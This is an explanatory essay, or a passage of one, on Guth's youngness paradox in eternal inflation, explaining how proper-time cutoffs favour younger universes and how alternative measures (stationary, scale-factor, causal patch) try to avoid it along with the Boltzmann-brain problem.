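# Guth's youngness paradox and the measure problem in eternal inflation

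## Why does eternal inflation make probabilities hard to define?

Inflation is a burst of extremely fast expansion that, on the standard account, came before the hot big bang. In many versions of the theory, it ends in some places but continues forever in others, producing infinitely many regions that each look like a whole universe from the inside. The theory then predicts very little without a measure, which is a rule that assigns relative probabilities to kinds of events that each happen infinitely often. Finding the right rule is the measure problem. One of the simplest candidates implies that we should almost certainly find ourselves in a much younger universe than ours. This is the youngness paradox, which Alan Guth, a physicist at MIT and one of the founders of the theory of inflation, described in a 1999 talk, *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*, and again in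 2007 in *Eternal inflation and its implications*.

### How inflation can go on forever

Inflation needs a state of matter called the false vacuum, which has a high energy density that cannot drop quickly. Unlike an ordinary gas, a false vacuum keeps its density as it expands, so doubling its volume doubles its energy. Guth reasons that whatever stretches the region must supply this energy, so the region must pull back against it. Its pressure is therefore negative and, in suitable units, equal in magnitude to its energy density (p = −ρ). In general relativity, both mass and pressure produce gravity. The acceleration of the expansion is proportional to −(ρ + 3p), which is +2ρ for a false vacuum, so gravity pushes things apart. Distances then grow exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 10⁻³⁸ seconds if the energy density is the one that grand unified theories of particle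 physics suggest.

Eventually the false vacuum decays. Its energy turns into a hot soup of particles, and the universe then evolves as in the ordinary big bang theory. Inflation is attractive because it explains features that the older theory had to assume. For instance, the cosmic background radiation has the same intensity in every direction to one part in 100,000, which makes sense if inflation stretched one tiny, already uniform patch until it was larger than everything we can see.

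A false vacuum decays gradually and at random, like radium, but unlike radium it grows as it decays. Paul Steinhardt and Alexander Vilenkin found in 1983 that this can keep inflation going forever. Guth illustrates this with a one-dimensional strip of false vacuum. In the time the strip takes to triple in length, a third of it decays into a local universe, leaving two strips of false vacuum, each as long as the original. After the next step there are four, then eight. The fraction of the original strip that has escaped decay, (2/3)ⁿ after n steps, shrinks toward zero, but expansion stretches what remains to 2ⁿ times the original strip's length. By then, 2ⁿ − 1 local universes have formed. Guth calls them pocket universes because the more common term, "bubble", suggests that they are round, and many would be very irregular.

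Real decay is less orderly than this, and space has three dimensions, but expansion still competes with decay in the same way. Tomberg and Dimopoulos (2025) give the general condition in *Eternal inflation near inflection points*. If distances grow by a factor of e a total of N times, volumes grow as e^(3N), so inflation is eternal if the fraction of space still inflating falls no faster than e^(−3N). They also remark that "still inflating at a given time" has no clear meaning until one chooses how to slice spacetime into moments. That choice turns out to have fairly little effect on whether inflation is eternal, but it matters for probabilities.

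Some models have no false vacuum in the strict sense. Instead, a field called the inflaton rolls down a long slope of potential energy, and inflation lasts while the field is high on the slope. Andrei Linde showed in 1986 that this kind of inflation can also go on forever. In Guth's version of the argument, a region expands for one Hubble time, the time in which distances grow by a factor of e. Its volume grows by e³, or about 20, so it becomes about 20 regions of the original size, which then evolve independently. In each of them, the field rolls down by a definite amount and also receives a random quantum kick, up or down. The net movement is usually downhill, but if the chance of a net upward movement exceeds 1 in 20, then on average the field ends up at least as high as it started in more than one of the 20 regions. The number of such regions therefore grows with every Hubble time, and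 inflation never stops.

The kicks follow a bell curve, so the condition is that the typical kick must exceed 0.61 times the ordinary roll. More careful treatments give a somewhat lower threshold. For a long straight slope, Tomberg and Dimopoulos find that the square of the ratio of kick to roll must be at least 1/6, so the ratio itself must be at least about 0.41. *Renormalization in Liouville gravity and stochastic inflation* (2026) sets the threshold where the expected volume of space that leaves inflation becomes infinite, which in three dimensions gives the same number. The squared ratio also fixes the strength of the density ripples that inflation leaves behind, which astronomers measure at roughly 10⁻⁹. The stretch of inflation that we can observe was therefore far from eternal, and any eternal phase came earlier, higher up the slope. The measured ripples get slightly stronger at larger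 distances, and if this trend continues far enough beyond the visible universe, they reach the threshold.

Physicists still dispute whether inflation is eternal. Lechuga-Solis and Sudarsky (2025), in *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts*, object that quantum uncertainty about a field is different from random jumps in the field, and they see no solid argument for eternal inflation in its usual form. They favour spontaneous collapse theories, which alter quantum mechanics so that random jumps do occur without any measurement. In one such model, Piccirilli, León and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Eternal Inflation*, found parameter values that fit data from the Planck satellite and avoid eternal inflation, though the form of the model's collapse rate was chosen partly for that purpose. In string theory, a conjectured limit on how flat a potential can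 be would also forbid eternal inflation, but *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) cautions that this limit may only reflect which cases theorists have been able to study. Raphael Bousso, however, argues in *New Scale Factor Measure* (2012) that a single long-lived vacuum with positive energy is enough for eternal inflation, and the accelerating expansion observed today suggests that we live in one.

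### Why physicists need to count observers

The cosmological constant is the main reason for physicists to consider an infinity of universes that nobody can visit. It is the energy density of empty space, and the simplest explanation of the universe's accelerating expansion. Its value is about 120 orders of magnitude below the Planck density, the natural scale that comes from combining gravity with quantum mechanics. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares this to a dart landing 10⁻¹²⁰ centimetres from the exact centre of the board.

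In 1987, eleven years before astronomers detected the accelerating expansion of the universe, Steven Weinberg suggested an explanation for why the cosmological constant is so small. He calculated that galaxies could not form if the constant were much larger than about 10⁻¹¹⁸ of the Planck density. If the constant varies from place to place and is large almost everywhere, observers would exist only in the rare regions where it is small enough for galaxies to form, so they would always measure a small value. String theory seems to allow a vast number of vacua with different constants (Guth mentions perhaps 10¹⁰⁰⁰), and eternal inflation could create regions of space in all of them.

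Weinberg's limit by itself implies only that observers will not see a large value of the cosmological constant. To expect a value of any particular size below the limit, we must also assume that we are typical, meaning that we should reason as if someone had drawn us at random from all observers who share our evidence. Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, describes this as being "equally likely to be anywhere consistent with our data". The relative probability of two observations is then the ratio of how many times each occurs, so predicting the cosmological constant requires counting observations. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, point out that the answer depends on how one handles the infinite volume, and that most earlier calculations had in effect relied on one particular measure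 without specifying it.

### Infinity divided by infinity

In an eternally inflating universe, anything that can happen happens infinitely many times. The fraction of pocket universes with some property X is therefore an infinite number with X divided by an infinite total, which has no definite value. In a finite universe of any size, counting would in principle give the fraction.

Guth explains the trouble with the positive integers. What fraction of them are odd? Nearly everyone would say half, and there is a calculation behind this. Cut the list 1, 2, 3, 4, ... after the Nth entry. The odd fraction is exactly 1/2 if N is even and (N + 1)/2N if N is odd, and it approaches 1/2 as N grows. Now write the integers in a different order:

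1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ...

If the integers are listed with two odd numbers before each even one, every integer still appears exactly once, but the fraction of odd numbers among the first N entries approaches 2/3 as N grows. With ten odd numbers before each even one, the fraction approaches 10/11. The fraction depends on the order of counting, so the set alone does not determine it.

Guth and Vanchurin (2011) argue in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* that an infinite multiverse can itself be well defined. They note that mathematicians define the integers by a rule (each number has a successor), and argue that the laws of physics, applied step by step to some starting state, would define the multiverse equally well. On their view, we need a measure only to compare how often things happen in it.

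Unlike the integers, pocket universes have no natural order, because relativity rules out ordering them by when they form. A pocket universe expands to fill its own future light cone, the region that a light signal from its birth could reach. This leaves no false vacuum there from which a second pocket could form. Any two pockets that form out of the false vacuum are therefore spacelike separated, meaning that no signal from the birth of either could arrive in time for the birth of the other. There is no fact about which came first, and different observers will see them form in different orders. A physicist can still impose an order by choosing a way to slice spacetime into moments, but different slicings give different fractions.

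Different ways of handling the infinite volume can give nearly opposite answers. *Classical and Stochastic Trans-Planckian Censorship* (2026) considers what fraction of the volume produced by inflation violates a conjectured limit on how long inflation can last. When inflation is eternal, one standard method gives a fraction that tends to one. Another method, which keeps only the histories in which inflation eventually ends everywhere, gives a fraction close to zero.

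### Cutting off time

Most of the measures that matter for the youngness paradox are global time cutoffs, and they share one construction, which Guth and Vanchurin set out in detail. Begin with a finite patch of space. From every point of the patch, follow the path of an imaginary particle that starts at rest and falls freely. Give each particle a clock that starts at zero, and end its path when the clock reads some chosen value t_c. The end points together form the cutoff surface. Between the patch and this surface lies a finite piece of spacetime, in which one can simply count the events of type A and the events of type B. Then make t_c later and later and see where the ratio settles:

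P(A)/P(B) = lim N(A)/N(B) as t_c → ∞

If the paths encounter no eternal inflation, one picks another patch. Otherwise the choice of patch should not matter, because its influence fades as the cutoff moves later.

The choice of clock, however, makes a difference even in the limit. In Guth's tripling strip, the number of new pockets doubles at every step, so the latest step always accounts for just over half of all the pockets that have ever formed. De Simone and colleagues make the same point about realistic models, where most of the volume at any time is in pockets that have only just formed, near the cutoff, so the counts depend on exactly how one draws the cutoff surface. If the population grew more slowly than exponentially, pockets near the cutoff would make up a shrinking share of the total as the cutoff moved later, and the choice of clock would matter much less.

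Two clocks are important in what follows. Proper time is the time that an ordinary watch would show if the particle carried one. Scale-factor time measures expansion instead. If space around the path has stretched by a factor a since the start, the scale-factor time is t = ln a, so the clock advances by one unit whenever distances grow by a factor of e. Equivalently, dt = H dτ, where τ is proper time and H is the local expansion rate. De Simone and colleagues suggest picturing the particles as a uniform dust. Its density falls as e^(−3t), and the scale-factor cutoff arrives when the dust has thinned to a fixed density. (Where matter collapses the dust gets denser again, so they end each path the first time it reaches the cutoff value.)

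The relative rate of these clocks varies enormously between regions. In a false vacuum that grows by a factor of e every 10⁻³⁸ seconds, one second of proper time is 10³⁸ units of scale-factor time. In our part of the universe today, one unit takes more than ten billion years. Guth, David Kaiser and Yasunori Nomura stress in *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) that the two cutoffs weight volume in exactly the same way and differ only in the time coordinate. That difference is enough to make the proper-time cutoff produce the youngness paradox while the scale-factor cutoff avoids it.

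## Why does a proper-time cutoff say the universe should be younger?

Pocket universes form at a rate proportional to the volume of false vacuum. This volume grows exponentially in proper time, so the number of pockets does too. Guth takes the time constant to be about 10⁻³⁷ seconds, a typical value for inflation at the grand unified scale after allowing for decay. The number of pockets therefore grows every second by a factor of about exp(10³⁷), which has more than 10³⁶ digits.

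Wherever the cutoff falls, nearly all the pockets that formed before it did so within the last few time constants. Guth calls this an "incredibly youth-dominated society". An old pocket is larger than a new one, but this barely offsets the greater number of young pockets, because a pocket's volume stops growing exponentially once it has formed.

When growth is this fast, the rate of expansion outweighs almost everything else. Guth gives an example with two kinds of inflation. The first is 10^1,000,000 times more likely to start, but the second expands 0.001% faster. After one second, the faster kind fills more volume by a factor of about 10^(4×10³¹), and one would need to calculate that exponent to 25 significant figures to see the effect of the first kind's higher starting probability. Under a proper-time cutoff, the fastest-inflating vacuum therefore determines the growth rate of the whole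 multiverse.

### No civilisation one second ahead

To show how strange the consequences are, Guth asks whether any civilisation in the visible universe is more advanced than ours, a question that seems unrelated to inflation.

Let t_min be the shortest time after a local big bang in which a civilisation as advanced as ours can develop. Since we exist, our pocket must be at least t_min old. If another civilisation here is one second ahead of us, our pocket must be at least t_min + 1 second old. But pockets that old at the cutoff must have formed at least a second earlier, and there are fewer of them by a factor of about exp(10³⁷). If we know only that our pocket is at least t_min old, the probability that it is at least a second older than that is about exp(−10³⁷). So we should be almost certain that no civilisation in the visible universe is even one second ahead of us.

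Guth says his argument is the same whichever of the many definitions of "advanced" the reader chooses. The argument assumes a sharp minimum time, but there may instead be only a probability that rises with age. He believes that this would complicate the argument without changing the result.

The conclusion is consistent with searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, which have found no signals so far. Guth says it may explain the lack of signals, but he finds it more plausible that the result is a symptom of using the wrong probabilities. He repeated the argument and this assessment in 2007. The argument is a poor test of the measure, though, because it predicts the lack of signals we observe, and a real test needs a prediction that observations contradict.

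### A toy model with two answers

Guth also built a toy model to isolate the problem. Time advances in steps of length τ, and 2ⁿ pockets form at time nτ. Each pocket lasts for a time T, much longer than τ, and sentient beings populate it evenly throughout. How old is the pocket around a typical being?

Suppose we count only beings who live before a cutoff at 10τ. By then, 1,023 pockets have completed their first interval τ, 511 have completed their second and 255 their third. As the cutoff moves later, the shares of all beings in successive intervals approach 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mean age is then 1.5τ, however large T is. (Guth gives τ, which is the mean age of the pockets on the cutoff surface itself, including those that have just formed. The difference comes only from the discrete steps.)

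Now suppose we count all the beings in every pocket that forms before the cutoff, even those who live after it. Every pocket then contributes its whole history, so the mean age is T/2 wherever the cutoff falls. If τ is 10⁻³⁷ seconds and T is billions of years, the two answers differ by more than 50 orders of magnitude.

Both procedures eventually count every being in the model, but in different orders, as with the odd and even integers. With the first cutoff, most of the pockets counted are so new that nearly all of their beings live after the cutoff. Moving the cutoff later doesn't change this, because even more new pockets have formed by then.

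Guth said he did not know how to resolve the ambiguity. He thought that the question might have no probabilistic answer, or that one or both cutoffs might be wrong. He also thought the cutoff might be part of the physical theory, in which case the two procedures would represent two different theories, each logically consistent. He noted that the second procedure is roughly analogous to an alternative by Vilenkin, which takes probabilities from within a single pocket. He found the results of Vilenkin's method reasonable but not compelling.

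### Why the number of observers cannot compensate

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, give a general formula for the bias. Let τ now stand for the age of a pocket, meaning the time since its local big bang. The probability density for an observer to live at that age is

dp/dτ ∝ f(τ) exp(−3Hτ)

Here p is probability, H is the expansion rate of the fastest-inflating vacuum, and the 3 appears because volume grows as the cube of distance. The function f(τ) is the rate of observations at age τ in a single pocket, per unit of comoving volume (volume measured on a grid that expands with space).

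The number of pockets like ours that form before the cutoff time t is C exp(3Ht), where C depends on the starting conditions and on how often our kind of vacuum forms. An observation at age τ happens before the cutoff only if its pocket formed before t − τ. There are C exp(3H(t − τ)) such pockets, and each contributes in proportion to f(τ). C and exp(3Ht) are the same for every age, so they cancel when two ages are compared, leaving f(τ) multiplied by exp(−3Hτ).

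The function f(τ) includes everything about stars, planets and life. Bousso and colleagues expect it to have a broad peak at around 10 billion years, because early on the universe had no structure and eventually it will have no free energy. Such a function changes over billions of years, whereas the exponential changes over a tiny fraction of a second.

They compare observers who live 13 billion years after their big bang with observers who live 13.7 billion years after it, the best estimate of our universe's age at the time. The difference, 0.7 billion years, is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds. They assume that the fastest vacuum expands at a rate H of roughly the Planck rate, about 2 × 10⁴³ per second, as one would expect in string theory. The exponent, 3H × 0.7 billion years, is then about 10⁶⁰, so there are about exp(10⁶⁰) observers at 13 billion years for every one at 13.7 billion.

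The older pockets could not contain enough extra observers to make up for this. Guth estimates that the visible universe contains about 10⁹⁰ particles. Even if every particle were an observer at 13.7 billion years, and there had been only one observer at 13 billion, the ratio would be 10⁹⁰. Dividing exp(10⁶⁰) by 10⁹⁰ would leave the exponent unchanged to more than 50 significant figures.

The paradox remains even though most young universes are lifeless. Newborn pockets are by far the most common, but f(τ) is zero there, so they carry no weight. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011) makes the same point about regions that are still inflating, which have almost no matter and so no life. The formula counts only observers, and it still favours those who appear earliest.

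A better objection is that the derivation treats a pocket as a box of fixed comoving size. In general relativity, a pocket that forms as a bubble is infinite inside at any given age, so "observations per pocket" looks undefined. Bousso and colleagues therefore followed the freely falling paths across the expanding bubble wall. Paths that end up further from the centre take longer to reach a given age, so only a finite part of the pocket counts before the cutoff. The exact distribution is a function of position multiplied by a function of age, and the function of age is the same as in the fixed-box derivation.

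Their calculation ignores the clumping of matter and hence, as they concede, "all known observers". Where matter clumps, freely falling paths cross, and proper time along them becomes ambiguous. Tegmark argues in *What does inflation really predict?* that this ambiguity does not remove the bias, because the bias is already severe long before any paths cross.

### A sky that should be warmer

Nobody observes the age of the universe directly, but we can measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, which falls as a pocket ages. A sky at 2.75 K instead of today's 2.73 K corresponds to a time about 150 million years ago, according to *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (2011). At Guth's growth rate, pockets that much younger than ours outnumber pockets of our age by a factor of about exp(5 × 10⁵²).

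Temperature and age do not match exactly, since some places are slightly warmer or cooler than average. Bousso and colleagues allow for this with a bell curve around the average temperature at each age, T_av(τ), with a width of about one part in 100,000. The probability density for observing a temperature T is then

dp/dT ∝ ∫ dτ [f(τ)/T_av(τ)] exp[−3Hτ − 10¹⁰((T − T_av)/T_av)²]

For now, they leave out all observers younger than 10 billion years. The average temperature falls as τ^(−2/3), so it was about 3.3 K at that age. The factor exp(−3Hτ) drops so steeply that only the very start of the integral matters. The result is a narrow bell curve around 3.3 K, and our 2.7 K is far outside it. Lowering this minimum age makes the conflict worse.

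Extending the bell curve down to 2.7 K gives a suppression of about exp(−3 × 10⁸). This is far milder than exp(−10⁶⁰), though the measure still fails by a huge margin. The suppression is milder because, under this measure, abnormally cold patches in young pockets are much more common than whole pockets that have had another 3.7 billion years to cool.

Tegmark calls this the coolness problem and puts the probability of seeing a temperature below 3 K at 10^(−10⁵⁶). The exponent is roughly the growth rate Tegmark assumes multiplied by the age of the universe, so the low probability reflects the time the sky takes to cool.

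The exponents in these papers differ mainly because they are based on different assumed rates for the fastest expansion. I have converted them to the same two comparisons in the table below.

| Source | Growth rate of volume, per second | Advantage of being 1 second younger | Advantage of being 700 million years younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guth | 10³⁷ | exp(10³⁷) | exp(2 × 10⁵³) |
| Tegmark | 2 × 10³⁸ | exp(2 × 10³⁸) | exp(5 × 10⁵⁴) |
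| Bousso and colleagues | 6 × 10⁴³ | exp(6 × 10⁴³) | exp(10⁶⁰) |

Nobody knows the true rate, but the paradox would disappear only if the fastest-inflating vacuum grew on a timescale of billions of years, far slower than the inflation these theories describe.

### Boltzmann babies

The limit of 10 billion years was only a convenience. Without it, the formula favours ever younger observers, and evolution soon becomes too slow to produce them. A random quantum fluctuation can assemble an observer directly from the hot, dense matter of a new pocket. This is extremely improbable in any one pocket, but the measure reduces the weight of observers who take billions of years to evolve by an even larger factor.

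Bousso and colleagues conclude that typical observers under a proper-time cutoff are fluctuations of this kind, which they call Boltzmann babies. The name plays on "Boltzmann brains", observers that fluctuations produce in an old, empty universe. A typical observation would then be of the hot early universe, but we see a cold, old one with a long history of stars and galaxies. The argument assumes that we can reason as if we were typical observers, which Bousso and colleagues defend and others dispute.

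### At the centre of the world

Physicists had noticed odd consequences of using proper time before Guth's talk. In 1994, Linde, Linde and Mezhlumian found in *Do We Live in the Center of the World?* that, at a given proper time, most of the space with a given density lies near the centres of enormous spherical regions where the density is lower than in the surroundings. If we live where most of the space like ours is, we should be near the centre of one of these regions.

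The cause is again the advantage of starting late. In their model, space expands fastest when the inflaton is near the top of its range, close to the Planck density. The regions that stay there longest gain the most volume, but their density must then fall unusually quickly to reach a low value by a fixed time. It falls through a series of downward quantum jumps, about 40 times the normal size on the scale of the visible universe. Such jumps are suppressed by a factor of about exp(−1,000), but the extra expansion more than outweighs this suppression. Each jump leaves the centre of a region with less energy than its surroundings, which produces the hole. The authors checked this result with computer simulations.

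They were much less sure what it meant for us. In their example, a hole has a density of 10⁻²⁹ grams per cubic centimetre at the centre and 100 times more at the horizon. This region would be less than 5 billion years old, too young for life like ours, and no galaxies could form near its centre. They pointed out that we live on the surface of the Earth even though there is far more empty space around it, so volume alone is a poor guide to where observers are. The effect also disappears if one measures time by the expansion of space instead of by clocks.

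In a 1996 sequel, *Nonperturbative Amplification of Inhomogeneities in a Self-Reproducing Universe*, Linde, Linde and Mezhlumian confirmed the result and named the holes "infloids". They preferred to draw no firm conclusions about our part of the universe until physicists had settled the choice of measure.

Linde (2007), in *Towards a gauge invariant volume-weighted probability measure for eternal inflation*, replied to Guth and Tegmark that the original distribution "was not supposed to be used in anthropic considerations". That distribution, from the earlier paper by Linde, Linde and Mezhlumian, *From the Big Bang Theory to the Theory of a Stationary Universe*, described how the volume of the universe divides among different conditions at a given time. For questions about observers, Linde pointed to a later proposal that avoids the paradox by comparing regions as they reach the same temperature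 or density. He therefore considered the youngness result a paradox rather than a problem.

This seems a fair defence of the original distribution, though the 1994 paper did consider, with many caveats, what a typical observer would see. But it does not justify using the proper-time cutoff to count observers. Linde accepted that the old prescription was incomplete and, in the same paper, proposed a correction that starts the clock separately for each outcome.

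## Which measures avoid the paradox, and at what cost?

A measure can remove the youngness bias by giving late events more weight. If it gives them too much, events in the distant future dominate the count. Physicists therefore also check whether each measure gives too much weight to Boltzmann brains, the observers that random fluctuations would produce in an old, empty universe.

### Boltzmann brains

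If the cosmological constant is truly constant, accelerating expansion will eventually thin out everything in our universe except the energy of empty space, leaving what physicists call de Sitter space. This space still has a temperature of about 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, so random fluctuations occasionally produce complex objects in it and, given enough time, will produce a brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Janssen notes that such a brain would most likely vanish very quickly.

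In *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008) explain why these Boltzmann brains are a problem. Only a finite number of ordinary observers ever evolve in a given comoving volume, but Boltzmann brains keep forming there for as long as the vacuum lasts. If it lasts forever, they eventually outnumber ordinary observers, however rarely they form. An ordinary observer would then share all her memories with infinitely many Boltzmann brains, so she should assume that she is one of them and expect her next experiences to be incoherent. Our experiences stay coherent, which counts against any theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate.

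The physicist Don Page concluded that the least unattractive way to keep Boltzmann brains, observers formed by random fluctuations, from outnumbering ordinary observers was for our vacuum to decay within about 20 billion years. In eternal inflation, though, there are infinitely many of both, so their ratio depends on the measure.

*Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026), for example, still uses the test to limit how long a cyclic universe can take to repeat. But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects it. It argues that observers with no prior preference among hypotheses would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contained none, while observers with a suitable prior would make ordinary inferences even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. If this is right, failing the test is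 no reason to reject a measure.

Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki (2008), in *Stationary Measure in the Multiverse*, point out that Boltzmann brains in old pockets are not a problem for the proper-time cutoff. The cutoff gives almost no weight to anything that happens late, which is also why it leads to the youngness paradox. Any repair has to restore weight to observers like us without also restoring it to Boltzmann brains.

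### Counting inside one pocket

A year before Guth's talk, *Unambiguous probabilities in an eternally inflating universe* (Vilenkin, 1998) proposed comparing volumes within a single pocket universe, which avoids comparing pockets of different ages. This works because each pocket is infinite from the inside, even if the false vacuum around it started as a finite region. The pocket's wall expands forever, and a surface of constant age inside the pocket curves along the wall without ever reaching an edge. One can therefore count within a large sphere on such a surface and let the sphere grow. The count excludes younger pockets, so their enormous number doesn't affect the result.

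Guth called this alternative very attractive but noted that it works only for quantities that vary continuously within a pocket. If a quantity is the same throughout each pocket but takes discrete values that differ between pockets, how common each value is cannot be determined from a single pocket. Weinberg's explanation of the cosmological constant depends on such a comparison between pockets if each vacuum in string theory has its own constant.

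Vilenkin and others later extended the method by estimating how common each type of pocket is and then counting observers in an equal comoving volume of each. Bousso and colleagues object that the original version predicts, with probability 1, that we are Boltzmann brains, because it counts observers over the whole future of each volume, which contains infinitely many Boltzmann brains. Vilenkin changed the measure in 2007 to avoid this, but Bousso and colleagues consider the change ad hoc. They also object that the comparison of volumes is well defined only if bubble walls are infinitely thin and bubbles never collide.

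### Resetting the clock

The stationary measure keeps the proper-time cutoff but corrects for different starting times. Linde illustrates it with a false vacuum that can decay in two ways. Each leads to a period of ordinary inflation, which lasts for a time t₁ in one case and t₂ in the other. No space of type 1 has finished inflating before t₁. After that, its volume grows as

V₁ ∝ Γ₁ exp(3N₁) exp[3H(t − t₁)]

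Here Γ₁ is the rate of that decay, N₁ is the number of times distances grow by a factor of e during the ordinary inflation, and H is the expansion rate of the false vacuum. The formula for type 2 is the same with different subscripts. If t₁ is longer than t₂, comparing the two types at the same clock time gives type 2 an extra factor of exp[3H(t₁ − t₂)], which is the youngness bias.

Linde instead compares the volumes at equal times after each began its steady growth. This amounts to multiplying the count for each outcome by exp(3HΔt), where Δt is its delay. The bias cancels:

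P₁/P₂ = Γ₁ exp(3N₁) / [Γ₂ exp(3N₂)]

The old method, in Linde's words, was like "comparing apples to the trunks of the trees".

The same correction fixes a problem with predictions for laboratory experiments. A proper-time cutoff gives far more weight to observers who see an unstable particle decay slightly earlier, so every unstable particle should seem to decay almost at once. Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki show that the stationary measure restores the ordinary probabilities within pockets of one type.

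Δt is hard to define in general, and Linde warned that a small error in it could cause a very large error in the probabilities. If H is the Planck rate, an error of 10⁻⁴¹ seconds changes a ratio of probabilities by a factor of more than 10²⁴⁰.

Bousso and colleagues looked for a definition of Δt that would give a sensible temperature for the cosmic background radiation. They first set Δt for a temperature T to the time the average sky takes to cool to T. This would work if the sky had exactly the same temperature everywhere at a given age, but some patches of a young pocket are unusually cold. When the average is 3.3 K, the probability of finding a patch at 2.7 K is lower by a factor of about exp(3 × 10⁸), but the correction treats the patch as if it had taken billions of years longer to cool, and multiplies its weight by about exp(10⁶⁰). The factor is even larger for still colder patches,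 so the measure predicts the coldest possible sky.

Their other definitions failed in different ways:

- **Time until the first expected observation.** The probabilities no longer add up. A first result of "heads or tails" arrives sooner than a first result of "heads", so the combined outcome gets a smaller correction than either outcome alone.
- **Time until the count grows steadily.** Every temperature gets the same delay, so the youngness bias remains.
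- **Time since the path crossed the bubble wall.** The youngness bias disappears, but infinitely many Boltzmann brains enter the count.

Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki replied that the first calculation resets the clock too late, after averaging over different histories. In a simplified version of their argument, the inflaton jumps up or down once in every Hubble time. Each jump is recorded as a 0 or a 1, so a string of digits describes the history of each place. Changing any digit changes the density of matter on some scale, so different strings lead to distinguishable universes. Each string therefore needs its own delay. One should add up the histories that lead to a sky of the same temperature only after correcting for every delay.

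A cold patch in a young pocket then no longer gets extra weight for the pocket's youth. A mild preference for cooler skies remains, because space has expanded more by the time they appear. The weight is proportional to 1/T³, so a sky at 2.73 K gets about 1.2 times the weight of one at 2.9 K.

This answers the objection about cold patches, but it requires a precise delay for every distinguishable history. The three authors suggest that a later version might distinguish only histories that can be told apart by measurement, or replace stationarity with something simpler.

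Their measure also handles Boltzmann brains well. It starts counting brains when their own number begins to grow steadily, so the long life of an old pocket gives them no advantage in the count. Their estimate for our type of vacuum is fewer than exp(−10⁴⁰) brains for each ordinary observer.

A remaining objection is that the factor exp(3N) may make the measure strongly favour universes with extremely large or extremely small Q, the strength of the density ripples that later become galaxies. Ten extra units of N increase a region's weight by a factor of about 10¹³, and the features of a theory that determine N also affect Q. Yet our universe's Q is in the middle of the range that allows life. The gravitational constant raises a similar problem, and the extended version of Vilenkin's method faces both. Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki accept that Q might be a problem, but say that nobody yet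 knows whether it is and that physicists have proposed several solutions.

The stationary measure remains in use. *Cosmological selection of a small weak scale from large vacuum energy* (2024) proposes a cosmological explanation for the small energy scale associated with the Higgs field. Its calculation first uses the proper-time measure, but this leads to the youngness paradox, so it switches to the stationary measure.

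### Measuring time by expansion

Guth, Linde and Vilenkin all helped develop the scale-factor cutoff in 2008. It measures time by how much space has expanded, which removes the cause of the youngness bias. On this measure, every inflating region grows at the same rate, so a vacuum that expands quickly has no advantage.

The total volume would grow as exp(3t), but some of it is lost to vacua that stop inflating or collapse. De Simone and colleagues, in their paper on the cosmological constant, find that it instead grows as exp(γt), with γ very slightly below 3. The difference depends mainly on the decay rate of the longest-lived vacuum. Observers who appear a time Δt later within a pocket are suppressed by a factor of exp(−γΔt), which nearly cancels the growth in their pocket's volume during the delay.

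At today's expansion rate, volumes in our universe grow by about 7 parts in 10¹⁸ every second. Under this measure, being one second later reduces an observation's weight by only that fraction, so the measure gives no reason to doubt that another civilisation is one second ahead of us. Over a billion years, the bias grows to a factor of about 1.2, compared with exp(10⁶⁰) under the proper-time cutoff.

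The change of clock also removes the problem with Q. Inflation that lasts N units of scale-factor time longer produces exp(3N) times more volume, but it also ends N units later, which reduces the number of such regions before the cutoff by almost exactly the same factor. The measure also agrees well with the observed cosmological constant, since it strongly suppresses values more than about ten times as large. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) adopts it for this reason, and because it avoids the worst problems of earlier measures.

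Whether the scale-factor cutoff passes the Boltzmann brain test depends on how quickly vacua decay. A pocket produces more brains as its volume grows, but the cutoff gives later events less weight. These effects nearly cancel, so each unit of scale-factor time adds roughly the same weighted number of brains until the vacuum decays. Linde, Vanchurin and Winitzki state that every vacuum must therefore decay faster than it produces Boltzmann brains.

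For a brain of about 100 kilograms in our vacuum, they estimate a production rate of roughly exp(−10⁷⁰), so even an extremely slow decay would be fast enough. But the rate could be as high as exp(−10²⁰) if any computer running the same program as a human brain counts and can form in any vacuum. They call the condition "a very strong requirement" and do not know whether string theory satisfies it. De Simone and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that the ratio of brains to ordinary observers can be small under certain assumptions about the vacua.

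Scale-factor time is also difficult to apply where space stops expanding. It nearly stops inside a galaxy, so a cutoff based on strictly local expansion would include the whole lifetime of any galaxy that formed before it. De Simone and colleagues prefer a clock that follows the average expansion of the surroundings. They describe three ways to build one, but none is clearly the most plausible. The choice has little effect on the count of Boltzmann brains, though it can affect other predictions.

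Regions with a negative cosmological constant are harder to handle because they expand and then collapse completely. If such a region starts to contract before the cutoff, the measure counts everything in it up to the final crunch. This gives extra weight to negative constants, although the one we observe is positive.

Vilenkin and Yamada (2020), in *Four-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse*, propose a clock that never runs backwards. They follow a small piece of space and add up its volume over proper time, which gives a spacetime volume that keeps growing even while space contracts. With this clock, the probability of a positive cosmological constant rises from 3% to 8%. They expect both figures to increase once the calculation includes the dangers to life in contracting regions, such as more frequent encounters between stars. Otherwise, the two cutoffs give similar results. The new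 clock is not unique, since adding up other positive powers of the volume would give similar measures.

### Counting what one observer can reach

Bousso took a different approach in *Holographic probabilities in eternal inflation* (2006). The causal patch measure follows a single worldline, the path of one particle or observer through spacetime, and counts only events that could send a signal to its end. Bousso's original version, the causal diamond, counts only those events that could also receive a signal from the worldline's start.

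The idea came from black holes. Quantum theory seems to require that information falling into a black hole comes out again in its radiation. That would create a second copy, which the theory forbids. No single observer can see both copies, so a theory that describes only what one observer can reach avoids the contradiction.

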